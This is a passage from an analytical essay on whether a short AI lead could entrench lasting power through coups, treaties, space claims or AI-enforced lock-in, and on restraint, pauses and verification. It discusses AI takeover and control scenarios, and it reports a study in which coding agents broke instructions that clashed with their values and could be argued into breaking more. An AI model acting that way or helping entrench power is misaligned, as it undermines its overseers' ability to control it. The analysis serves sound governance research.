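| Take over a state through exclusive access | Some soldiers and officials | 3 to 12 months |
| Take over a state through hidden loyalties | Institutions that buy and rely on the AI | 3 months to plant, 1 to 3 years to use |
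| Take over a state with loyal robots | Factories and authority over the armed forces | 3 years or more |
| Set a technical standard | Willing users | 3 to 12 months |
| Impose a treaty | Other governments' signatures | About 6 months |
| Impose a constitution | Control of the country | About a year |
| Claim resources in space by law | A legislature | Weeks |
| Occupy space on a large scale | Rockets and self-copying machines | 10 years or more |

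## What would outlast the lead

The last of the five premises is that what the holder entrenches outlasts the lead. One way to test this is to imagine that every rival reached the holder's level tomorrow, and ask who could then undo what the holder had entrenched and what it would take. The rivals would have equally good AI, but the holder would keep whatever else it had acquired while it led, such as land, factories, laws and allies.

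An arrangement is lead-dependent if, once rivals have caught up with the holder, at least one actor has the means to end it and would gain more by doing so than it would have to spend or risk, including retaliation. It is self-sustaining if no such actor exists. The actors to consider include the holder's own officials, soldiers and citizens, who can bring down a regime without foreign help.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to the fear that people will permanently lose control of their civilisation. Anyone arguing that this will happen has to show that people would hand many decisions to AI and also explain why they could not realistically take them back.

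### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who could undo it once rivals were equal | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on rival projects | Any state or company able to build its own AI | Low, unless the holder could still punish it |
| Treaty | Any party strong enough to withdraw | Lost benefits, and retaliation by the other parties |
| Captured state | Its own soldiers and officials, or a foreign army | Moderate against human troops, very high against loyal AI forces with nuclear weapons |
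| Claim on space | Anyone who could get there | Low if the claim exists only on paper, perhaps very high if the holder has settled the place |
| AI with fixed goals | Customers, who could switch, and governments, which could ban it | Low at first, higher once institutions rely on it |

A ban on rival projects depends on the holder keeping its lead, because a rival with equally good AI could fend off the holder's hackers and ignore its inspectors. But a ban that works stops anyone from becoming equal, so it might last a long time. It would have to work against everyone, though. If 20 groups each had a 1% chance a year of building a rival system unnoticed, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 18% in the first year and 87% within ten years. When economies diverge in Sytsma's model, the leader also stays dominant only because its rival never catches up.

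Most treaties last only while the parties want them to, and a country that signed under pressure would probably want to leave once it caught up. AI might change that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two nations that bind their automated armed forces to a treaty, or build third-party "treaty bots" to enforce it. The treaty could then stay in force even if both sides came to regret it, because a country that caught up would have no forces that would help it break the terms. Each side would have to verify that every military AI in both countries obeyed the treaty, which would take a much better understanding of how AI systems work inside than anyone has now.

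A captured state can survive among much stronger states. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although South Korea and the United States are far richer, because its army obeys and an invasion would be too destructive. A ruler with loyal AI forces and nuclear weapons would be even safer. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers could keep an arrangement in place indefinitely inside one country without dominating the world. Their country would only have to keep a stable share of world power, or become dominant later.

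Countries have long used temporary leads to gain lasting power by taking territory. Russia grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes much of its present power to that land. The paper also argues that star systems seem easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers might keep them. But a holder with a lead of a few years could reach only the Moon, some asteroids and the space around the Earth, all within range of its rivals.

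In a Forethought discussion, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider whether the United States could lock other countries out of space. They suggest that SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. Rivals might fight back, for example by jamming. The US share would also shrink as soon as others had good rockets, so before then the United States would have to put something in orbit that could defend itself. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader doubted that any single actor could dominate space permanently, given how hard it is to send power and data between planets.

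Copies of an AI system with fixed goals could exist for as long as anyone stored them, but once rivals caught up, people could use other AI with other goals. The holder's choice of goals would then keep shaping the world only if the system controlled something, such as an army, or if so many institutions relied on it that replacing it was expensive.

### Whether AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years

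Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for permanence in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that it would let an institution pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible and leave open how likely anyone is to do it. Their argument has four main premises.

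An institution must first be able to store its goals without loss. A text preserves only part of what its writers meant, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, and start a fresh copy whenever a question came up. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

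Digital error correction and spare copies would protect the stored mind. If ten sites each had an independent 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰, and the institution could replace any lost copy from the others. The only serious threat would be something that hit every site at once, such as a world war or a coordinated attack. A lead of months is plenty of time to make the copies, which would keep working after the lead ended.

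The stored mind must also have the intended goals to begin with. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier than aligning AI in general, because human-level AI would be good enough and its values would only need to roughly match the founders'. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, since it could stop anyone else from using cheaper, less carefully checked AI. A holder whose rivals are six months behind could not spend two years making sure of its AI's goals without losing its lead.

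The second premise is that copies can check one another for drift. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- reset systems often to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly;
- have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more;
- give many fresh copies the same problem, with the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers;
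- inspect the systems' internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

If all this failed, an institution could forbid its AI to think about whatever caused the trouble or, in the extreme, halt work in philosophy or even technology. A holder could still use the milder precautions after losing its lead, because they need only computers and patience. The extreme ones require lasting dominance, because a country that stopped developing technology while its equals continued would soon be unable to defend itself against them.

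The third premise is that the institution's enforcers neither defect nor die. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, other threats, such as coups, matter more than old age, and loyal AI soldiers would help a dictator more than immortality would.

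Watching the whole population would be expensive at first. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, running an AI system on eight chips to watch each person on Earth day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper, and they think a dominant institution could manage with far less surveillance. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or settling in space without permission.

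A short lead can't satisfy this third premise by itself, because a large robot force takes years to build. But the holder may not need the lead for all of those years. A ruler who had already taken over a state could keep replacing soldiers and police with robots after foreign rivals caught up, as long as those rivals were unwilling to invade.

The fourth premise, that no outside force can interfere, depends most on dominance. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that has uncontested military and economic power, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to set up. Natural disasters would then be a minor danger. They cite an estimate that the natural risk to civilisation is about one in 10,000 a century, which would give an average lifespan of a million years. AI that didn't need crops or sunlight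 would also be harder to destroy than people.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, takes a similar view of where the argument is weakest. Ageing, generational change, disorder and natural shocks have all helped to stop past rulers from keeping their societies unchanged, and technology might put an end to them. Competition between societies is the factor least likely to disappear. It might end if a lead of a few months became equivalent to several centuries of progress, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space turned out to be easy to defend. Only the first requires one project to dominate the rest. The other two could keep several equal powers in place for a very long time, each free to keep its own society unchanged.

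Rivals might also intervene before they caught up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that other countries could demand access to the leading country's model by threatening war or threatening to withhold parts that chipmakers need. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten in this way.

### Why the effects might not wash out

Rulers have rarely made anything permanent, because they died, could not choose the next generation's values and could not build institutions that kept following their wishes. New technology might remove all three limits within a few decades. MacAskill disputes the common inference from history that the effects of present actions will eventually fade. He compares history to roulette, where the wheel is unpredictable while it spins but the ball always settles in one slot.

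The second limit may matter most. Most new beings after AGI would probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose what those systems wanted. A dictator would not need to watch or frighten a population designed to approve of the regime. The same technology could also stop moral change in a free society, if each generation designed the next to share its opinions. People might even alter themselves. MacAskill imagines a zealot who chooses to have a faith that no evidence could shake.

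Effects can also outlast the arrangement that caused them. Under the definition MacAskill takes from *AGI and Lock-in*, a feature of the future is locked in once we are much less uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run. Whether the United States or China became dominant after superintelligence arrived might affect the far future even if the dominant country's system of government later changed beyond recognition. The test of equal rivals would miss this kind of permanence because it covers only whether the arrangement itself would survive.

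A ruler need not achieve permanence in one step. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government could last forever only if its risk of losing power shrank quickly enough from one period to the next. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but would certainly fall eventually. If the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

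The philosopher Christian Tarsney has a name for whatever might end such a run. An "exogenous nullifying event", as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work explains, is a later event that wipes out the difference an action made. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, builds models in which it is harder to make a predictable difference to the further future. If nullifying events arrive at a constant rate *r* a year, the chance that a difference survives for *t* years is

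e^(−rt)

If differences disappear at a rate *r* of 1% a year, half are gone within 69 years. An arrangement would need a yearly risk below one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. MacAskill's mechanisms are all ways of lowering *r*. He expects the range of possible values for the future to narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. That figure is a judgment, and nobody can yet measure *r* for an institution run by AI.

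### Drift, factions and unreliable AI

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality would make values stable. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it needs constant changes and still decays. Hanson also thinks permanence would require one power to take over the world, which he considers unlikely, and that even such a power would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

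Finnveden and colleagues accept the point about aliens, though a billion years would be permanent enough for most purposes. They argue that an institution run by AI could guard against drift by consulting an unchanged copy of the original AI system, which no firm or nation can do. The founders' instructions could still be hard to apply. Suppose they told the original to keep all decisions democratic, and people later ask whether a million copies of one AI system should have a million votes. Copies of the original that had heard the arguments in a different order might honestly disagree. Comparing many copies' answers would make the result less arbitrary, but it could not show what the founders intended if they had no intention on that question.

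Factions are another danger. If a ruler filled the government with copies of his own mind, each copy might want to be in charge. A group of executives who agreed on how to seize power might disagree about what to do with it, and they would have no time to settle this if the window were short. They could make every AI system obey one central interpreter of their goals, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, but any faction that took over the interpreter would then control everything. Several interpreters that checked each other would be safer but would lead to more disputes.

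Current AI systems also give some reason to doubt that the holder's AI would reliably follow instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on programming tasks where instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The models readily broke instructions that went against those values but resisted pressure to abandon the values. They also tended to break more instructions as they read more arguments for doing so.

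This weakens the idea that copies could outvote a faulty one. If each of 11 copies had an independent 5% chance of a misjudgment, a majority would be wrong about six times in a million. But the models in the experiment drifted in a consistent direction, and a vote can't correct an error that every copy shares. Frequent resets would help more, because they would remove the accumulated arguments. The experiment used instructions given to existing models, so it is only weak evidence about goals that a future developer deliberately trained into a system. It does suggest that a rival who knew what an AI system valued could use that knowledge to turn the system against its orders.

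*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more general doubt about permanence. Organisms cope with an unpredictable world because they have many values that pull in different directions, whereas a system that pursues only one goal would adapt badly to anything new. *AGI and Lock-in* lets the founders choose goals as complicated as they like, so the objection doesn't rule out permanence. A dominant institution can also stay rigid because it has no competitors. But the objection is more serious for a holder with a short lead, because a rigid system could lose ground to its equals every year.

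### Arrangements that rivals would rather keep

Equal rivals can also demand new terms, as the members of Intelsat did, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States wanted a quick agreement and got favourable interim terms by promising to renegotiate later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, removed the American company Comsat as manager of the system and capped the United States' share of the votes at 40%. By then the Soviet Union had set up a rival network. The United States' privileges depended on its lead, but the other members kept the organisation when they renegotiated the terms.

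Many arrangements might outlast the lead because a rival that tried to undo them alone would spend more than it gained. Suppose that ten countries use a standard that the holder imposed. A better one would be worth 3 a year to each of them, but only after seven had adopted it, and switching would cost each country 10. A country that switched alone would pay 10 and gain nothing. If all ten switched together, each would recover its costs in a little over three years. The old standard therefore lasts until someone organises a joint switch.

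Law can make a holder's rules even harder to undo. The American occupation of Japan ended in 1952, but the constitution adopted under it was still unamended more than 75 years after it took effect. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum, and supporters of amendment never secured both. Many Japanese people had also come to like the constitution. A holder who wanted its rules to last would therefore do well to make them acceptable to most people and hard to amend.

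AI could make this middle kind of arrangement less durable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI diplomats could broker agreements that take people too much work to negotiate, and that AI delegates could examine both sides' secrets, report only the final deal and forget the rest. Once rivals had caught up with the leader, they would all have such negotiators. Countries might then replace a bad standard within a few years, when it might once have lasted for generations because nobody could get enough of them to move together. An arrangement would be safer if it benefited some of the countries whose consent was needed to change it, since better negotiation would not make them want to give it up.

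### When a short lead is enough

The results of a lead can end with it or long outlast it. China's silk monopoly lasted for many centuries but ended when China lost its lead in making silk. But a company could publish its best model's parameters in an afternoon, and nobody could ever recall all the copies. Human extinction, which Finnveden and colleagues count as a form of lock-in, would be just as permanent, and someone with the right weapon might need only days to cause it.

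The holder of the lead must keep it through every step that others would otherwise block in setting up an arrangement that has to keep working. A ruler taking over a state needs the lead only until the takeover is complete, and can replace the soldiers with robots later. Settling space would take a longer lead unless rivals accepted the holder's claim, because any who caught up during the work could interfere with every launch.

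A holder can also use one short-lived arrangement to gain time for the next, if each lasts longer than the next takes to prepare. Sabotage that extended a six-month lead to eight months could be decisive if the holder needed only one more month to complete a coup, but it would be worth little if the next step took three years. A six-month lead is more likely to produce a permanent dictatorship in one nuclear-armed country than a permanent world government, because the dictatorship could survive alongside equally powerful countries, while the world government would need its rivals to stay weak or consent.

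## Restraint: what the holder might choose not to do

A holder that could entrench something may decide against it, and the fourth premise then fails. Restraint can take four forms:

- Non-use: the holder stays ahead but does not attack, coerce or disarm anyone.
- Spending the lead on safety: the holder slows its own progress and uses the time to make its AI safer, which lets rivals get closer.
- Sharing: the holder gives others some of the income, access to the AI or a say in its use.
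- Advance commitment: a project accepts limits before anyone knows who will lead.

These forms of restraint can conflict. A project that uses up its whole lead on safety has no lead left to share. Even if a project never uses its lead, everyone else can still be vulnerable to its decisions.

### Why people might hold back and an AI might not

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people with a decisive advantage might not use it, partly because they dislike risk and have limited wants. A government will rarely stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of getting ten times as much. If the value it places on territory grows with the square root of the territory's size, it would want at least a 32% chance of success before taking that gamble. An actor that valued territory in proportion to its size would accept any chance above 10%.

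Bostrom's other reasons concern how people make decisions. People follow rules, such as never striking first, even when breaking them might benefit them. They may not realise how strong they are. Their organisations are also divided, so members of a project may fear that one faction will turn on the rest once there are no outside enemies. Conquest also kills people and costs money. Several of these reasons may have influenced the American government while it alone had atomic bombs.

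An AI might have none of these reasons for restraint. If it wanted as many copies of some object as possible, a second galaxy would be worth as much to it as the first. Copies of the AI might share its goals and so have no reason to fear one another. It might also find a way to take over with little violence or risk. People who controlled such an AI would then lose one of their own main reasons for restraint, the violence and risk of conquest.

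Aversion to risk can also lead a holder to act. If it expects its rival to gain a decisive lead next and use it, waiting is risky too. A cautious government that would never try to conquer the world might still sabotage the rival's research for a few months.

### Staying ahead to set the rules

Anthropic wants democracies to gain a lead of 12 to 24 months and use it to shape the rules and norms for AI. In its preferred scenario for 2028, China does not match the newest American models until 2029 or 2030, and the United States negotiates with China from a stronger position. Anthropic also argues that a very close race pushes companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It describes the competition as having no finish line, and it does not propose disarming anyone.

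A long lead would make restraint easier, but the proposal doesn't specify how much of the lead anyone should use for safety. In its preferred scenario, the lead is still growing. A stronger position would also give the United States less reason to accept limits on itself, so the lead that helped bring China into negotiations might make an even-handed agreement less attractive to Washington.

Such a lead would also be hard to get if followers depend mostly on copying. In the simple version of Gan's model, where the leader moves at speed ν, the follower's own research adds *a*, and copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, the raw lead settles at

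(1 − a/ν) / δ

In the main case, the lead is six months. To reach Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, the United States would have to cut the rate of copying by between a half and three-quarters. If copying continued as before, even stopping all of the follower's own research would raise the lead only to seven and a half months. Chip controls would therefore have to reduce copying as well as slow the follower's research. They would extend the lead more if followers did more of their own research than the main case assumes.

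### Promises to step aside or share the profits

OpenAI made the best-known advance commitment in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

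The promise's status is now uncertain. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that do not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But OpenAI did not withdraw the charter, and kept it on its website with the clause intact.

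Even in full force, the clause would be a weak restraint. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close to success. The clause also wouldn't limit OpenAI if OpenAI were ahead, because it applies only to a follower. If the second-placed project joined the first, the two would have less reason to rush, but their combined lead over everyone else would be larger.

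The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would instead apply to the winner. A company would sign a contract to give away part of any profits above a level that only a transformative breakthrough could explain, such as 1% of world output. Signing would cost little in advance, because few companies expect to become that rich. If world output were $100 trillion, the 1% threshold would be $1 trillion. A company that had promised 20% of its profits above that threshold and earned $5 trillion would owe $800 billion.

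The company would still have $4.2 trillion, and it would still have sole control of the AI because a windfall clause shares only money. The clause might not share much money either if the company kept its best model for internal use, since the model might then earn very little profit.

### Plan A: an agreement that nobody should lead alone

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends preventing anyone from gaining a sole lead. In its main storyline, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries advance slowly together. Kokotajlo co-wrote the plan, and Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him describes a cautious decade of solving safety problems, spreading power widely and keeping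 the whole process reversible.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control where new chips go. They would find existing chips by tracing sales records and looking for data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of the chips. They would then move the chips they found to data centres that inspectors from both countries could audit, using monitoring technology that would take a year or two to prepare.

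The two countries would together raise a common ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety. They would also limit economic growth to zones that both could monitor, because a difference in growth could create another sole leader. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years.

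Plan A gives China a plausible reason to agree, since a tie is better than losing. It is much less clear why the United States would give up a winning position. Alexander says the scenario makes America wise by "narrative fiat", while requiring other countries to behave realistically. Plan A therefore illustrates what a restrained leader could do without providing evidence that a leader would choose restraint.

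Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others have their own interests and would bargain over access and security guarantees. Another critique, *AI 2040*, says the deal has detailed rules for monitoring computers but almost none for making decisions. The two governments would still have to agree on when to raise the ceiling and what to do if they disagreed about safety.

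Inspectors might also be watching the wrong thing. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant worried that researchers would discover an algorithm so efficient that it needed few chips. Another noted that if both governments knew the algorithm, each could run it secretly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying what large data centres do is workable, with purpose-built hardware and a jointly checked facility for private calculations. It rates the prospects as much worse for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons, where inspections would be politically difficult. Two countries could therefore agree on how capable their AI may become and still compete over the weapons they give it.

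*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter approach and includes the full text of a treaty that would halt work on superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until people could develop it safely. That would give researchers more time, but the treaty would also have to stay in force for longer.

### How long a leader can wait alone

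In Gan's main case, a leader that stops improving its AI stays ahead for at most 12 months, or a few months less if the follower has more computers.

Pausing could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance that the leader's own takeoff ends in catastrophe if it goes at full speed. In the resulting model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research.

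But these figures hold only if whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for example by intervening against it. If the follower goes on to finish too, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the pause and 99% without it. So spending a lead on safety would make the world only slightly safer if the leader then refused to use its advantage, at least while the follower's safety research remained poor.

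The timing of a slowdown also matters. A government might limit how much risk its own companies could take each month, which would slow them most near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. In Gan's model, such a limit cuts the chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI alone from 75% to 65%, but it raises the chance for the world from 80% to 97%, because the follower gets close to the leader just as both are building their most dangerous systems. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff works better. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe for the world is 41%.

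The delays companies have announced are far shorter. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei published a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead.

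Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that runaway self-improvement takes six more model generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that point by only 12 weeks.

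Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal, resuming slowly only if China refuses. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long safety will take, no leader can secure enough time on its own.

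### How long two rivals can wait together

A joint pause avoids this limit because the gap stays the same. But each country could secretly resume, and Gan asks how long they could deter each other from doing so.

In the example, each country values a joint pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A country that gets caught in time ends up in a race. It will therefore keep to the agreement if the chance *q* of being caught is high enough that

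1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

This requires *q* to be at least 32%. Inspectors must find a cheat before it catches up. If it can catch up sooner, they must look harder, which costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is all it gains from pausing instead of racing.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, though their AI stays the same. The later the follower cheats, the more chips it can use to catch up.

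| Length of pause so far | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 months | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement stops being worthwhile. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even at the start. In the main case, the agreement would last until month 25.5 if the follower promised to match the leader's safety research and inspectors could verify that promise, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

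The agreement ends much earlier if the follower does more of its own research. It lasts until month 8.0 if the catch-up time at the start is 9.1 months, but only until month 2.5 if the catch-up time is 7.6 months. Judging by China's share of the world's chips in 2024, these shorter times may be closer to the truth, so Gan's 18.9 months could be optimistic.

A threat to resume the race must also be credible. When Gan replaces the invented payoffs with the model's own risks, based on the 75% chance of catastrophe, racing at the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then works until month 10.4. If the chance is 25%, the threat is credible at once, but a pause gains so little that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. Very high and fairly low estimates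 of the danger can therefore both undermine an agreement.

However, Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main case, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because the follower would have little left to copy after overtaking the leader. The follower's brief lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it quickly, as in a software attack.

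Plan A's pause would last about five years, far beyond any of these dates, but a country that cheated would have fewer chips. If it hid 1.5% of its compute and research speed grew with the square root of compute, its secret project would run at about 12% of full speed. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A country could instead seize its audited data centres and use them openly, but its rival would notice at once and have the whole catch-up time to respond.

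### When a moratorium is in a country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common view that racing is always the better choice for a country, whatever its rival does. It models two states that each either race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better winning is than losing, how certain both states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

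A simplified version with invented odds shows how this works. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. They start level, so each has a 50% chance of winning if both race or neither does. If only one races, it has a 90% chance. The winner's choice determines the risk of catastrophe.

| How bad a catastrophe is | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | Outcome |
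|---|---|---|---|
| C below about 2 | Race | Race | Both race |
| C from about 2 to 22 | Pause | Race | Depends on trust |
| C above about 22 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

In the middle row, each state would pause if it could be sure that the other would too. Inspections could help, because neither state wants to cheat. The first threshold also falls if losing is less terrible. If the loser still got half the value of winning, a state would prefer pausing alongside its rival once C reached only about 0.5. A leader could therefore make a pause more likely by credibly promising not to dominate the loser.

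When one state is ahead, Roussel and colleagues find another possible outcome, "Subversion". The leader, likely to win anyway and afraid of catastrophe, pauses. The follower sees its only chance and races. Opponents of a pause have this case in mind, and a leader's restraint alone can't prevent it.

The model makes a moratorium plausible but doesn't show that one is near. Roussel and colleagues accept that the range of conditions for one currently looks limited, but argue that the range is growing because fear of AI is rising, citing polls and public statements by researchers. The governments that would have to sign may be less afraid of AI than the public is, or more afraid of each other. Two of the paper's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium.

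### Who could enforce a promise

A promise is hardest to enforce just when it starts to matter. A court can order an ordinary company to pay what it owes under a windfall clause, but it could do little about a holder that controlled the government or that no police force could overcome.

Even before that point, a company often judges its own compliance. A nonprofit foundation legally controls OpenAI and should put its mission before profit. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is one of the two who do not. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reached agreements with OpenAI over this structure, so officials outside the company have some power to object.

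Recent promises are also vague, and a promise without a number or a date is hard to enforce. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and his co-author want AI companies to agree on these limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Because the limits would change over time, Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that they amount to no limits.

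Outsiders could enforce more if they had people inside the company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei wants in law, including independent evaluators with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could notice if a company began using its best model in secret, which would help enforcement if the company could not dismiss them and they could report to someone powerful.

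Plan A relies on physical vulnerability as well. It would put some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of the other side. A government that broke the deal would risk losing those computers, whatever its courts decided. Friedman replies that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, and that vulnerability does not always bring stability, because in a crisis each side might want to strike first.

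Commitments also weaken over time. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while the American and Russian limits on strategic weapons held for decades before they lapsed in 2026. Even an agreement that restrains a leader for just two years may be enough if the lead would have lasted only one year.

### Whether restraint passes the choice to someone else

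One project's restraint doesn't bind the next. If five projects in turn gained a decisive lead, and each had an 80% chance of holding back, there would be a 33% chance that all five would. A long lead held by a single government may also pass through several leaders with different views.

Anthropic raised a similar worry in June 2026, warning in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might be harder to control. But according to Dace's summary in *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, Anthropic also thinks that if one developer paused without any way to verify that others had done the same, it could let the least cautious developers take the lead. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company plans to help build the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would need.

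This worry applies more to a leader that stops than to one that keeps advancing but doesn't attack. If rivals only catch up with the leader, nobody has a decisive lead, and they may all keep one another in check as the industrial powers did. A rival gets the choice only if it then pulls far enough ahead. In Gan's main case, the rival would struggle to do that because it had relied on copying. A rival with as many computers as the leader would find it easier.

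A holder tempted to act before a worse project gets the chance should ask how likely that project is to gain a decisive lead. Suppose the holder thinks its own use of the advantage has a 10% chance of ending badly, and the next project's use has a 40% chance. Acting first is safer only if the next project has more than a 25% chance of gaining such a lead. If the holder's own risk were really 30%, the threshold would be 75%. Most projects probably think they are more trustworthy than their rivals, and they can't all be right, so a holder has good reason to distrust an estimate that favours acting.

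## A historical test: the American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent for a first decisive lead began on July 16, 1945, when the United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico. No other country had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. The monopoly lasted 49 months, which is several times as long as any measured lead in AI and among the longer leads in Bostrom's technology races. Historians can now compare what each government believed at the time with the other side's records.

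### Where the four years came from

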